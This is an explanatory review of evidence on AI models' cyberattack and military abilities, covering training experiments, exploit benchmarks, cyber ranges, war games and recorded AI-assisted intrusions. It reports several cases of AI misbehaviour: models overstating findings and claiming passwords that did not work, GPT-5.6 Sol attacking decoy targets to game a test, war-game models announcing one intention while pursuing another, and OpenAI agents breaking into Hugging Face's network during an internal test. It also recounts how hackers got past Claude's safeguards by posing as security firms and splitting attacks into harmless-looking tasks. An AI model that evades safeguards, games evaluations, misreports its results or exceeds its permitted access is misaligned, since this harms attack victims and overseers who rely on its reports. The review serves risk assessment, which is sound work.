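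A filter could remove more clearly offensive material, such as code that hides an intruder from security software, and keep ordinary repairs. One reason to try this is that Claude Opus 5, after training without cyber tasks, was much weaker at exploiting flaws than at finding them. None of the removal experiments described here tested such a filter.

### Adding practice in hacking

Training a model on security tasks can raise its scores on similar tasks. *Cyber-Zero* (2025) reports gains of up to 11.4 percentage points on three collections of capture-the-flag puzzles. Such training usually requires a working copy of each puzzle for the model to attack, but *Cyber-Zero* used simulated records of attempts instead. Its best model performed about as well as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, which were strong general models in their time but are now well behind the leading ones.

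*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025) examines how much an attacker with a fixed computing budget could improve an agent, a model that runs commands and acts on the results. The attacker could use the budget to prepare the agent in advance or to run more computation during the attack. Even a small budget substantially improved the agent's performance on a set of capture-the-flag puzzles, especially where one attempt did not affect the next. Because the attacker could refine the agent's working procedure as well as train the model, the experiment is better evidence that a single test can understate a model's abilities than evidence about training data.

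OpenAI's experiment on gpt-oss-120b found much less. Wallace and colleagues assumed a skilled attacker who had OpenAI's own training methods and could spend millions of dollars on computation. They first trained the model to stop refusing requests, then used reinforcement learning on 264 capture-the-flag puzzles, most of them below professional level, and kept the professional ones for testing.

The trained model did slightly better than the original on the professional puzzles, but the difference was within the margin of error. Neither version completed an attack on any of five simulated networks without hints, and neither did OpenAI's o3, a stronger model that the researchers used for comparison. Other attempts to raise the puzzle scores, including training on another model's successful solutions, added no more than four percentage points. Repeated attempts would help an attacker, but Wallace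 and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 tries per puzzle to solve three-quarters of the professional set. An attacker might manage that many while searching public code in private, but so many failures on a live network would risk discovery.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that an internal safety group reviewed these tests and concluded that the model had not reached "High", the company's threshold for serious cyber or biological risk. OpenAI had an interest in a low result because it was deciding whether to release the model. But the failures on the simulated networks were clear enough that this interest could have had little influence on how they were interpreted, and the company's stronger model failed there too.

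The same approach worked better in biology, for reasons that help explain the weak cyber result. The original model refused many biology questions, so its score rose once it began to answer them. Web searches also supplied facts that it lacked. In the cyber tests, the original model had never refused, and searching rarely helped. After the training, the model did not try to search in 74% of cases, and it found something useful in only 4%. Most of its failures had little to do with security. It wasted time on slow commands, misused its tools, ignored hints or abandoned promising approaches too soon. OpenAI had already trained the model extensively in this kind of general work, so training it on a few hundred hacking puzzles added little.

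Much of the difference between these experiments probably comes from the model's starting ability. A model with little command-line practice can improve a good deal by learning how to work through a puzzle, even if it learns few new facts about security. A model that already has this practice needs to learn something harder to improve.

Task difficulty also matters. A small improvement can be enough for a model to solve an easy puzzle, but an attack on a whole network requires many correct steps. The amount of training differs too. Wallace and colleagues describe their training set as small and incomplete, with many cryptography puzzles but no zero-days from real software. Their result shows that this training had little effect on this model, but it does not rule out a larger effect from thousands of realistic tasks.

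The closest comparison from 2026 is OpenAI's, between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6-Cyber. Both were far stronger than gpt-oss-120b, so a weak starting model can't explain the narrow gains from the extra training. But the comparison is less controlled than the gpt-oss-120b experiment because OpenAI also changed the model's refusals.

### Adding military material

The American company EdgeRunner AI makes models that soldiers can run on a laptop without a network connection. *EdgeRunner 20B* (FitzGerald, Lazaridis et al., 2025) describes how the company fine-tuned gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of OpenAI's two open-weight models, on 1.6 million questions and answers that other models had generated from military documents and websites. The company then compared the fine-tuned model with GPT-5, at the time one of the strongest models available, on four sets of questions about infantry and other combat work,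 battlefield medicine, cyber operations and general military knowledge.

Each model answered at three levels of reasoning effort, which gave 12 comparisons. EdgeRunner 20B was significantly better in three and worse in two, and the other seven showed no significant difference. Several of those seven are weak evidence that the models perform equally, because the tests were small. On the 142 cyber questions at medium effort, for example, EdgeRunner 20B made about 39% more errors than GPT-5, but the margin of error was larger than that difference. On general military knowledge, EdgeRunner 20B made about 5% fewer errors at medium effort, and this result is more reliable because the test had 5,000 questions. The model also kept nearly all of its general ability in science, mathematics and following instructions.

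The published military scores don't include gpt-oss-20b before the fine-tuning, so they don't show how much the military training helped it match the much larger GPT-5. The original model may already have been close to GPT-5 on these questions. In the company's trial runs, a model trained on the military material eight times did no better on the general military questions than one trained on it once, so repetition, at least, added little.

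The tests are also very different from the military work that causes most concern. The published examples cover subjects such as camp sanitation and how artillery units should respond to enemy fire when their communications are under attack. The company marked the answers against official doctrine. It had generated most of the questions from the same kinds of documents as the training data, though it removed questions that closely matched that data. High scores show that the model can recall and explain what manuals contain, but not that it can find a target in surveillance data or judge whether a strike is lawful.

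After fine-tuning on more than a million military examples, the model still refused almost as often to discuss military matters that its safety training treated as dangerous. In *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) tested this with 221 questions written by US Army veterans, who chose questions that soldiers commonly ask but that a civilian model was likely to refuse. The original gpt-oss-20b refused 97.0% of them, and the fine-tuned EdgeRunner 20B refused 96.7%. This direct comparison supports the distinction between what a model can do and what it will agree to do.

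The team ran the same questions on 31 general-purpose models. The table gives a selection, along with three of the company's own models.

| Model | Answered | Refused | Evasive, blank or lacking information |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.7% | 25.8% | 7.6% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 46.6% | 33.5% | 19.9% |
| Grok 4 | 42.1% | 45.1% | 12.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.0% | 60.3% | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.2% | 95.2% | 0.6% |
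| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 1.8% | 98.2% | 0.0% |
| EdgeRunner 20B | 3.0% | 96.7% | 0.3% |
| EdgeRunner 20B, altered to refuse less | 69.5% | 29.0% | 1.5% |
| EdgeRunner Medium | 63.7% | 33.8% | 2.6% |

Most of the unusual responses from Claude 4.5 Sonnet were blank, which the researchers attribute to filters outside the model. EdgeRunner Medium, fine-tuned from a different open-weight model made by the French company Mistral, refused far less than EdgeRunner 20B. This suggests that a military model's refusals depend heavily on the model its makers start from. The version of EdgeRunner 20B altered to reduce refusals lost about 2% of its score on military tasks on average. Altering it further, until it answered about 93% of the questions, increased the loss to 14%.

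These rates don't describe ordinary military use, because the veterans selected questions that would provoke refusals. Johns, Jin and colleagues (2026) found very few refusals in *ARMOR 2025*, when they gave 21 models 519 multiple-choice questions on the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics. They had checked the questions by hand to avoid violent content. GPT-5 Mini averaged 94.3% correct answers on ARMOR 2025 but refused 94.7% of the veterans' questions.

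ARMOR 2025 also counts any answer that doesn't match one of the three options as a refusal, so some of its few refusals may be badly formatted answers. One of its questions asks when an attack that will kill civilians is lawful. Choosing the correct rule from a list is much easier than applying it to incomplete intelligence about a real building. Neither set of questions measures how often a model would refuse to help with an actual strike.

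### From small models to the largest ones

The removal experiments show that training data can determine whether a model learns a narrow, factual subject. The evidence on targeted training supports a more limited conclusion, that practice on security tasks can cause real gains whose size depends on what the model can already do. OpenAI found almost no gains in a model that had general training but little ability to sustain work on long tasks. The experiments show even less about ability in military work, because the EdgeRunner results lack the necessary baseline.

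These results may not apply to the largest models. The biggest text model in the filtering experiments had 6.9 billion parameters, and the trend towards stronger filtering is based on models with no more than 5 billion. The experiments mostly measured how well a model predicts text or answers short questions. A leading model can also reason at length, search the web and test its ideas on a computer, so it has more ways to work around a gap in its knowledge. Roland and colleagues also did not test how their methods interact with training after pretraining. A developer might filter a subject out of the pretraining data and then restore part of the skill by rewarding the model for solving related tasks.

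The weak result for gpt-oss-120b may carry over even less well to newer models. gpt-oss-120b failed largely because it managed its time badly, misused tools and gave up early, and newer models are much better in all these respects. GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, completed most of the scenarios on OpenAI's cyber range. If a model sometimes completes a long attack, reinforcement learning has successes to build on, so the same amount of hacking practice could have a larger effect. The effect could also be smaller if general training has already taught the model most of what the practice would add. Wallace and colleagues did not expect their reassuring result to last, and warned in 2025 that even small open models might reach OpenAI's "High" level of risk if progress continued at a similar pace.

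## Tests of models on cyberattack and military tasks

Tests of hacking ability range from puzzles that a person can solve in a few minutes to searches for new flaws in the latest version of a web browser. Tests that more closely resemble real attacks cost more to build and run. In 2026, models improved so fast that within months several tests no longer distinguished between the best models.

### Capture-the-flag tasks

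A capture-the-flag task tests one skill on a small program or website with a deliberate weakness. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) sorts its tasks into four levels, the highest called expert. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports a success rate of 73% for Anthropic's model on the expert tasks. No model could complete any of them before April 2025.

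AISI also expresses its results as a time horizon, the length of task (in expert working time) that a model completes 80% of the time. It timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes. In February 2026 AISI calculated that the horizon of the best models had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. In November 2025 it had estimated a doubling time of eight months.

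AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May, puts Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 well above that trend, but the tasks were too easy to show how far above. Only six take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, even though AISI allowed only 2.5 million tokens per task. Without that limit, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a time horizon.

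Capture-the-flag tasks leave out much of what makes an attack difficult. Each task is known in advance to contain a weakness within reach, whereas an intruder may spend days on a system that has none. The task also ends where an intruder would have to move on to the next machine. A model that fails these tasks is unlikely to manage a real attack, so the low scores of a few years ago were informative. High scores are less informative, because a model can have every skill the tasks test and still fail to combine them.

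### Exploit-writing benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a common scoring method. Exploit-writing benchmarks use real software flaws that developers have since repaired. The tester describes a flaw to the model, which must turn it into a working attack. Some older benchmarks, such as CyberGym, a set of 1,507 past flaws, require only that the model crash the program. A crash shows that the flaw is real but not that an attacker could gain anything from it.

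ExploitBench tests models on flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. It gives a model a version of V8 with one of 41 flaws, along with the fix for that flaw. V8's sandbox, a barrier meant to contain the damage from such flaws, stays on. Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos Preview reached the top level, running any code it chose, on 21 of the 41. No other model did this in the same testing software, though one did it twice with its own software. For one flaw, Mythos Preview wrote an exploit that worked almost every time, while the publicly known ones worked only sometimes. Reliability matters because an attacker may get only one attempt before the target notices. Seunghyun Lee, who helped create the benchmark, had once discussed the same approach with another exploit writer, and they had dismissed it as too complex.

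ExploitGym covers more software, with 898 flaws in the Linux kernel, V8 and many other programs. Its standard version is easier in one respect, because some of the usual defences are turned off. With a limit of two hours per task, Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw in 157 cases and the older Claude Opus 4.6 in 15. Mythos Preview's 157 successes are 17% of the total, but many of the flaws probably don't let an attacker run code at all. The benchmark's creators told Epoch AI that 60–70% of them do, which would make Mythos Preview's success rate on those flaws about 27%.

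A third benchmark, SCONE-bench, measures success in dollars. The model attacks copies of smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency. Cheng and colleagues used 12 contracts whose real exploits became known after every tested model's training data ended. With eight tries at each, Mythos Preview exploited all 12 and took a simulated $35 million, about 75% more than the next-best model. A model's total depends heavily on whether it exploits the contracts that hold the most money. Much of the gap arose because only Mythos Preview exploited every contract. Only one other model exploited either of the two hardest.

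By September, ExploitBench was no longer useful for measuring the strongest models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model, scored 100%. OpenAI suspected that the training data included information about the publicly known flaws used in the test, so it built a new version from 20 serious V8 flaws made public between June and August. The model scored 39.0% on this version and 42.4% on ExploitGym, according to noze's commentary *GPT-6 Astra*.

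Memory could explain part of the fall from 100% to 39%. But OpenAI chose the newer flaws for their severity, and they may be harder to exploit, so the fall doesn't measure how much the model had memorised. Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws during this test, which it could not have done from memory.

A model can also raise its score by attacking the test itself. OpenAI placed decoy targets in the computer systems surrounding the hardest ExploitGym tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, attacked the decoys in 56% of these tests when it ran without its usual safeguards. Astra never attacked them and still solved some of the tasks.

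In September, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 matched or beat Mythos 5 across the company's internal cyber tests and substantially outperformed Opus 5 on ExploitBench and ExploitGym.

Exploit-writing benchmarks measure a skill that attackers use against machines whose owners haven't yet installed a published patch. ExploitBench gives the model the patch, which those attackers also have. The benchmarks don't test whether the model can find a flaw that nobody has pointed out, or what it can do after the first break-in.

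### Cyber ranges

AISI's cyber range The Last Ones simulates an attack on a small company's network in 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. It could not complete a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system. The model got stuck on the ordinary computers it had to get through first, so the failure is poor evidence of how well it can attack industrial equipment.

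AISI later received a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. No model had completed the Cooling Tower range before. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts.

An attacker who can try repeatedly needs only one success. If attempts are independent, meaning that one failure does not change the chance of the next, a model with a 30% success rate fails five times in a row with probability 0.7⁵, or about 0.17. It therefore has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five tries. At a 60% success rate, the probability of five failures falls to 0.4⁵, or about 0.01, and the chance of at least one success rises to 99%. The weaker version was therefore already fairly reliable for an attacker who could keep trying.

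Real attempts are rarely independent. A model that misunderstands one step may fail there every time, and a failed attack may alert the network's owner, who then closes the way in. Ten attempts also give only a rough estimate of the success rate. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 65%, which would put the chance of at least one success in five tries between 29% and more than 99%. The rise from three successes to six could be luck. Two models that both succeed 45% of the time would differ by at least three successes in ten attempts each about a quarter of the time. The newer version's success on Cooling Tower makes it more likely that the improvement is real.

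Both ranges were easier to attack than a well-run company network. They had no people or programs to detect intruders and respond, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The model also started with access to the network, which a real attacker would first have to gain. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own, but that the tests could not show whether it could attack well-defended ones. The tests may also understate the model's ability, because its results were still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens.

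AISI spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the American security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. The range simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research and keeps its office, management and research systems in separate parts of the network. Unlike earlier ranges, it has no planted route to the target. The model starts on a machine connected to the network, without a username or password for the company's systems. It has to obtain the scrambled form of the chief administrator's password in the research section, which would give it control of the Windows machines there.

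AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run on the Zero Energy range, while GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in none. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports 12 successes in 12 completed runs for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 in 11 for GPT-6 Astra. A model with a true success rate of 75% would succeed twelve times in a row only about 3% of the time, so GPT-6.2 Astra's true rate on this range is probably higher. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

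The models received the objective and no further guidance. To get past the defences, they ran experiments to test hypotheses about how the company's services worked, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges. The behaviour is better evidence of general problem-solving than a success on The Last Ones, where the model only has to find the route that the designers left.

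*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists AISI's many caveats. A faulty router setting let the models pretend to be inside the network, so they could reach protected machines without first breaking into the outward-facing ones. AISI had also switched off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, because it didn't work well in the simulation. The network was small and had no cloud services, which most real companies use. These faults made the range easier than AISI intended, but they probably don't explain the contrast with Sol if Sol faced the same network. AISI had turned off the safeguards of all three models, so the results show the models' abilities but not what an ordinary customer could get from them.

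Zero Energy had automatic security software on its machines, but no security staff and no AI system to investigate alarms. A company with a good security team might notice unusual activity during a 15-hour attack and disconnect the affected machines, or it might miss the activity, especially at night. AISI's test doesn't show which is more likely. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) nonetheless treats the progress of such models as a change in the risk that all organisations face.

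Other evidence suggests that models are relatively weak at avoiding detection. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, based on work with OpenAI, reports average scores on short evasion tasks of 52% for Astra and 51% for Sol, about the same as GPT-5.2-Codex and GPT-5.3-Codex had scored. Over the same period, scores on vulnerability research rose from about 75% to 100%. The set of evasion tasks is small, and a few that every model fails could be keeping the average flat. Still, the lack of progress means that success on an unguarded range may not carry over to a guarded network.

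Models have improved much faster on Irregular's longer scenarios. GPT-5.3-Codex had completed none of them in February. Irregular reports an average success rate of 27% for Sol and 59% for Astra on CyScenarioBench, its set of multi-stage attacks. Astra succeeded at least once in 9 of the 10 scenarios. Mythos Preview had scored 29.2% on this benchmark and Mythos 5 36.7%, according to figures that Epoch AI collected.

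### Searches for unknown flaws

In the most realistic tests, the model searches for zero-days in software that people use, so an attacker could have exploited any flaw it finds. But nobody knows how many flaws the software contains, so testers can't calculate what share the model missed. The number it finds also depends on how much code it searches and how much computing time its users pay for.

The most striking evidence about Mythos Preview is a rise in recorded software flaws after Anthropic gave the model to selected companies through Project Glasswing, a programme for securing important software. Epoch AI counted the serious flaws recorded for 21 notable organisations and found that the totals exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May. However, Project Glasswing also included up to $100 million in credits for using Anthropic's models, and companies that suddenly spend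 far more on searching will find more flaws even if the model is no better than the previous one.

Results from curl, a widely used program for transferring data, were much more modest. Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw and reported four others that turned out to be false. curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding problems than earlier tools. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that AI was already very good at finding flaws. However, curl is an unusually hard test because it is among the most heavily checked programs in the world, and its developers had reportedly already used several AI scanners on it. Even a much better model would have found almost nothing if those scanners had already caught nearly all the flaws.

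Software with more flaws left in it would make a better comparison. XBOW, a security testing company, ran Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 on its own tests. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer flaws, or 55% fewer when it also had the source code. XBOW also found that giving GPT-5.5 more time often produced equal or better results for less money. The model was weaker at tasks that required judgement, such as deciding whether a command was safe to run.

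XBOW's results also show a limit on what a model can learn from reading code. Mythos Preview's performance fell more when it lost access to the running system than when it lost the code, even when the flaw lay entirely in the code. A test on source code alone would also miss the many flaws that come from how a company has configured its software, or from the interaction of parts that are safe on their own.

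### The dispute over Mythos Preview

In a June 2026 review, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into a single index of cyber ability. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Some early comparisons had found the two models roughly equal, partly because they used an earlier version of Mythos Preview and partly because both models scored near the maximum on several older tests.

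The index is evidence of a large gain in writing exploits, since most of its benchmarks measure that skill. Much of the gain came from ExploitBench, ExploitGym, SCONE-bench and AISI's ranges. Anthropic helped develop SCONE-bench and itself ran the Claude models on ExploitBench, although ExploitBench's creators checked the results. AISI's ranges are therefore important evidence, because a government body built them and ran the tests. Epoch AI could not identify a public benchmark for finding flaws in source code that was still hard enough to separate the best models. It concluded that the size of Mythos Preview's advance in this skill was uncertain, and that the model's clearer advantages were fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws were serious.

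Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, criticised Anthropic's claims within days of the April announcement. In *The Observer*, she noted that Anthropic had not compared the model with existing automated security tools or given false-positive rates. In *The Guardian*, she objected that the restricted release prevented independent experts from checking the claims. In June she called the announcement "a marketing post".

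Two outside organizations, AISI and XBOW, have since tested Mythos Preview, and both found a substantial advance. This resolves much of Khlaaf's objection about access, but the objection still holds for most researchers because Anthropic and its partners decided who could use the model.

There is less evidence on false positives. Four of the five reports on curl were false, but the maintainers still said there were few false positives, and Cloudflare, another company that used the model, agreed. Mythos Preview's skill at writing exploits probably reduces false positives, since a working exploit proves that a flaw is real. Neither account gives a general false-positive rate. Measuring one would require experts to check every report from a large and varied set of programs.

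Of Khlaaf's requests, the one for a comparison with existing tools has been met least. Most of the published figures compare Mythos Preview with other AI models. A company deciding what to buy, or a government judging how much danger the model adds, would also want to know what ordinary security scanners could find in the same code for the same money. The curl maintainer's remark is the closest thing to such a comparison, and it supports Khlaaf's position.

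### Real software in autumn 2026

Irregular's FrontierCyber tests models on 226 challenges that use current, off-the-shelf software and hardware. Each challenge has a goal that testers can verify, such as running code on a server. Irregular doesn't plant any flaws. Depending on the challenge, the model may have to find a new flaw or use a known one in a realistic setting. Astra solved 86 challenges and Sol solved 34.

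| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The difficulty ratings are predictions and don't match the results very well. Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones, and Astra did better on hard than on medium. The overall rise is more informative than the differences between levels. Because the models failed every elite challenge, the benchmark still has room to measure stronger models.

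Astra's successes included several zero-days. It found a memory error in a widely used open-source database and wrote an exploit that let it run commands with the database server's privileges. On an up-to-date mobile device, it found a way for an app that only had permission to read text messages to change or delete them. It also used a flaw in a common browser to run its own code, but Irregular had turned off the browser's sandbox, which an attacker would normally need a second flaw to escape.

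OpenAI reports that Astra did escape a browser's sandbox in a different test, led by experts. The model built a chain of exploits that ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a web file. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary user account full control. A hardened system is one whose makers or owners have added defences and removed easy ways in. OpenAI concluded that Astra was its first model to reach "Critical" on its cyber risk scale. A model reaches that level if it can produce working zero-day exploits for many hardened critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

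Irregular, by contrast, concluded that the abilities it observed were not enough to successfully attack fully hardened targets. Irregular and OpenAI may have used different targets and different standards for "hardened". OpenAI may also have given the model more time or a better setup. Constantin reports that AISI saw the Zero Energy results as support for OpenAI's rating. Those results are mainly relevant to the second route to "Critical", because the models received only a general goal. However, they come from one simulated network that nobody was guarding.

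### War games

There are fewer tests of military ability than of cyberattack ability, and they are harder to score. In a cyber range, researchers can check whether the model obtained the administrator's password, but a war game has no agreed right answer, so they mostly record how the models behave.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had models play the leaders of eight imaginary countries over two simulated weeks. Their options ranged from peace talks to nuclear attack. All five models tended to escalate, often through arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The models included GPT-4 and Claude 2, both now far out of date. A version of GPT-4 without the later training that makes a model a safe assistant was notably more violent than the others.

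Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested newer models in *AI Arms and Influence* (February 2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. In 95% of the games, at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon, a smaller type meant for the battlefield, but all-out nuclear attacks were rare. The models sometimes announced one intention and acted on another. None ever chose to give in or withdraw, even when losing.

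These experiments are good evidence that a model's safety training doesn't reliably produce restraint in a simulated crisis, but much weaker evidence about what the same model would do in a real one. The models may have treated the exercise as a game or a story, where using a nuclear weapon has no real consequences. The available moves and the description of the crisis also affect the outcome. Human players escalate in war games too, so a high rate of nuclear use means little unless it is compared with the rate among people playing the same scenario under the same rules.

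The experiments also test models in an unusual role, deciding alone whether to launch a nuclear weapon. When a model instead summarises intercepted messages or suggests targets for an officer to review, the more likely dangers are a misidentified building or an officer who approves a suggestion too quickly. Researchers could test for both by giving analysts old intelligence files whose correct answers are now known, and counting their mistakes with and without a model's help.

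## Recorded cyberattacks that used general-purpose models

Real attacks include things that most tests leave out, such as defenders who respond and operators who choose their own targets. But nobody controls the conditions of a real attack as they would in a test, and the fullest account often comes from a company that sells AI models or security software.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected hackers using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into organisations' systems. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the intrusions succeeded.

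The operators chose the targets. They told Claude they worked for legitimate security firms, and their software divided each attack into small tasks that each looked harmless. Claude then did most of the hands-on work, from studying the networks to sorting the stolen data by its value as intelligence. People approved the main decisions, such as when to begin an attack, whether to use stolen passwords and which data to take. In one example, the model spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the work.

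Anthropic estimates that the model carried out 80–90% of the tactical work. It bases this on the pattern and pace of the requests, which reached several operations per second, but it doesn't define a unit of work. In the two examples for which it gives timings, the operator's share of the time was somewhere between 1% and 14%. Neither measure reflects how much each contribution mattered. For example, an operator might spend only ten minutes approving an attack that couldn't go ahead without that approval.

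Claude often overstated its findings, claimed to have passwords that did not work, and presented public information as an important discovery. The operators had to check its results, which Anthropic described as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. This obstacle is probably smaller now, since Epoch AI found that producing fewer false alarms was one of the clearer advantages of Mythos Preview.

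Outside experts questioned how much the report proved. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher quoted by CyberScoop, objected that the techniques were all off-the-shelf and that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise. These indicators are traces, such as the addresses of the attackers' machines, that help others recognise the same attack. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* points out that without them, other organisations can't tell whether the same group attacked them.

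Anthropic agrees with part of Beaumont's criticism, since it reports that the group relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools. The speed of the operation and how little work people did were new, but outsiders can't check either without Anthropic's records. The report doesn't name the victims or explain how Anthropic connected the group to the Chinese state. Anthropic had a commercial interest in the story, because it recommends AI for defence. However, the report shows that hackers got past Claude's safeguards, so Anthropic probably didn't publish it only as advertising.

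### The operation against Taiwan

On 12 August 2026 Dream, an Israeli security company, published a blog post about an AI-driven campaign against an unnamed Asian government. Most of what is publicly known about the operation comes from that post. *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign* (Blanchard and Satter, 2026) reports that the *Financial Times*, which Dream had briefed first, identified the targets as Taiwanese. The next day Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs confirmed that it had detected AI-assisted attacks on government agencies in July.

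Dream recovered an archive of 1,395 files that the hackers' system produced during the operation. SecurityBrief Asia reports that the system launched 12 waves of attacks over about four days, with up to eight agents working at once. By Dream's count, it compromised 85 government accounts and stole more than 2,500 personnel records. TechRadar's *World-first autonomous ‘end-to-end’ AI attack against Taiwan tied to Chinese hackers* reports that it then "hit" the nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies. Blanchard and Satter, however, describe the activity at the nuclear agency only as a search for weaknesses.

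The ministry found a mixture of manual work and AI agents, which suggests that the attack was not fully autonomous. Cris Thomas of the security company Semgrep also pointed out that somebody had to choose the target and set the objective. Dream's archive came from the agents' workspace, so it may contain little evidence of what people did elsewhere.

Collin Hogue-Spears of Black Duck, another security company, told TechRadar that the agents got in through familiar mistakes, such as passwords based on employees' identity numbers. The agents also searched for unknown flaws, but nothing they found led to a confirmed exploit on the live systems. The operation is therefore evidence that agents can try many routes quickly and persistently, but not that they have the skill in writing exploits that ExploitBench measures.

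Hogue-Spears also found that Dream's report does not identify the model, publishes no indicators of compromise, and contradicts itself on whether the agents installed a way to regain access later. TechRadar seems to have confused models with agents when it reported that the attack used eight AI models, since one model can run many agents.

The evidence that the hackers were Chinese is limited. The operator's notes were in Simplified Chinese, the script of mainland China, and the targets would interest Beijing. The stolen files were in Traditional Chinese, which only helps identify the victim. Dream did not link the operation to a state or a known group, and the ministry said only that the attack came from overseas.

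### Data theft from the Mexican government

In the best-documented criminal case of 2026, hackers used an AI agent to help compromise six Mexican government bodies between 27 December 2025 and 4 January 2026, according to the security company Trend Micro. The agent helped them break in and move between machines, and in some cases they stole data. Trend Micro's account draws on leaked conversations and matches two other reports. One of those reports included indicators of compromise, which Trend Micro used to confirm that all three described the same hackers. Anthropic's 2025 report did not allow this kind of check.

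How many people took part is less clear. Trend Micro tracks the hackers as a group, under the code name SHADOW-AETHER-040, while Darktrace's *Security after signatures* attributes a campaign against Mexican government bodies to a single operator. According to Darktrace, this person used commercial AI platforms to write exploits, study targets and process large amounts of data. If one person did all this in nine days, the models probably helped a great deal, whereas the same results would be less surprising from an experienced team.

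### Why the record is incomplete

A developer can see only how its own models are used, as Anthropic acknowledged in its 2025 report. SC Media's *Chinese actors leverage AI tools for automated cyberattacks* (2026) describes a campaign that combined products from two companies. In June 2026, researchers at Hunt.io, a security company, found 13 servers in Hong Kong that held the operators' logs and source code taken from victims. The targets included financial firms and government bodies in Thailand, Afghanistan and Taiwan. According to Security Affairs' *Claude Code and DeepSeek Powered Chinese Cyber Espionage Campaign*, DeepSeek-v4-pro, a Chinese model, chose the techniques and wrote the scripts, and the operators used Claude Code to carry them out. Neither Anthropic nor DeepSeek could easily have reconstructed the whole campaign from its own records.

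The choice of model also affects which attacks become public. The security company TeamT5 found that hackers preferred DeepSeek for large campaigns because it was cheap and easy to customise, CybersecAsia reports. Stricter safety measures made Western models harder to misuse. If hackers run an open-weight model on their own machines, the developer has no record of what they did. The cases that American companies publish therefore probably overstate the share of attacks that use American models.

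Investigators learn most from attackers who lose control of their records. Dream recovered an archive, Hunt.io found servers, and the Mexican case came to light partly through leaked conversations. More careful attackers may use AI just as much and never appear in a report, so the public cases may understate how effectively skilled groups use it. Public reports can also exaggerate AI's role, because companies that sell AI security products benefit from describing an ordinary intrusion as an AI attack. A rise in the number of reports may also mean that more people are looking for such attacks.

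AI may also make attacks harder to attribute. Investigators often connect attacks by finding the same code in several of them, but attackers can use a model to write new code with little effort. *China's AI-Enabled APT Operations Are Getting Interesting* (Uren, 2026) predicts that this will become a serious problem. It describes a Chinese espionage group that used AI to expand its collection of malicious software. The security company Bitdefender found seven families of remote-access tools in that collection.

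### The intrusion into Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, disclosed that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken into part of its network (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). The company could not identify the model behind the agents. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models had carried out the attack during an internal test. They included GPT-5.6 Sol, but the main one was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

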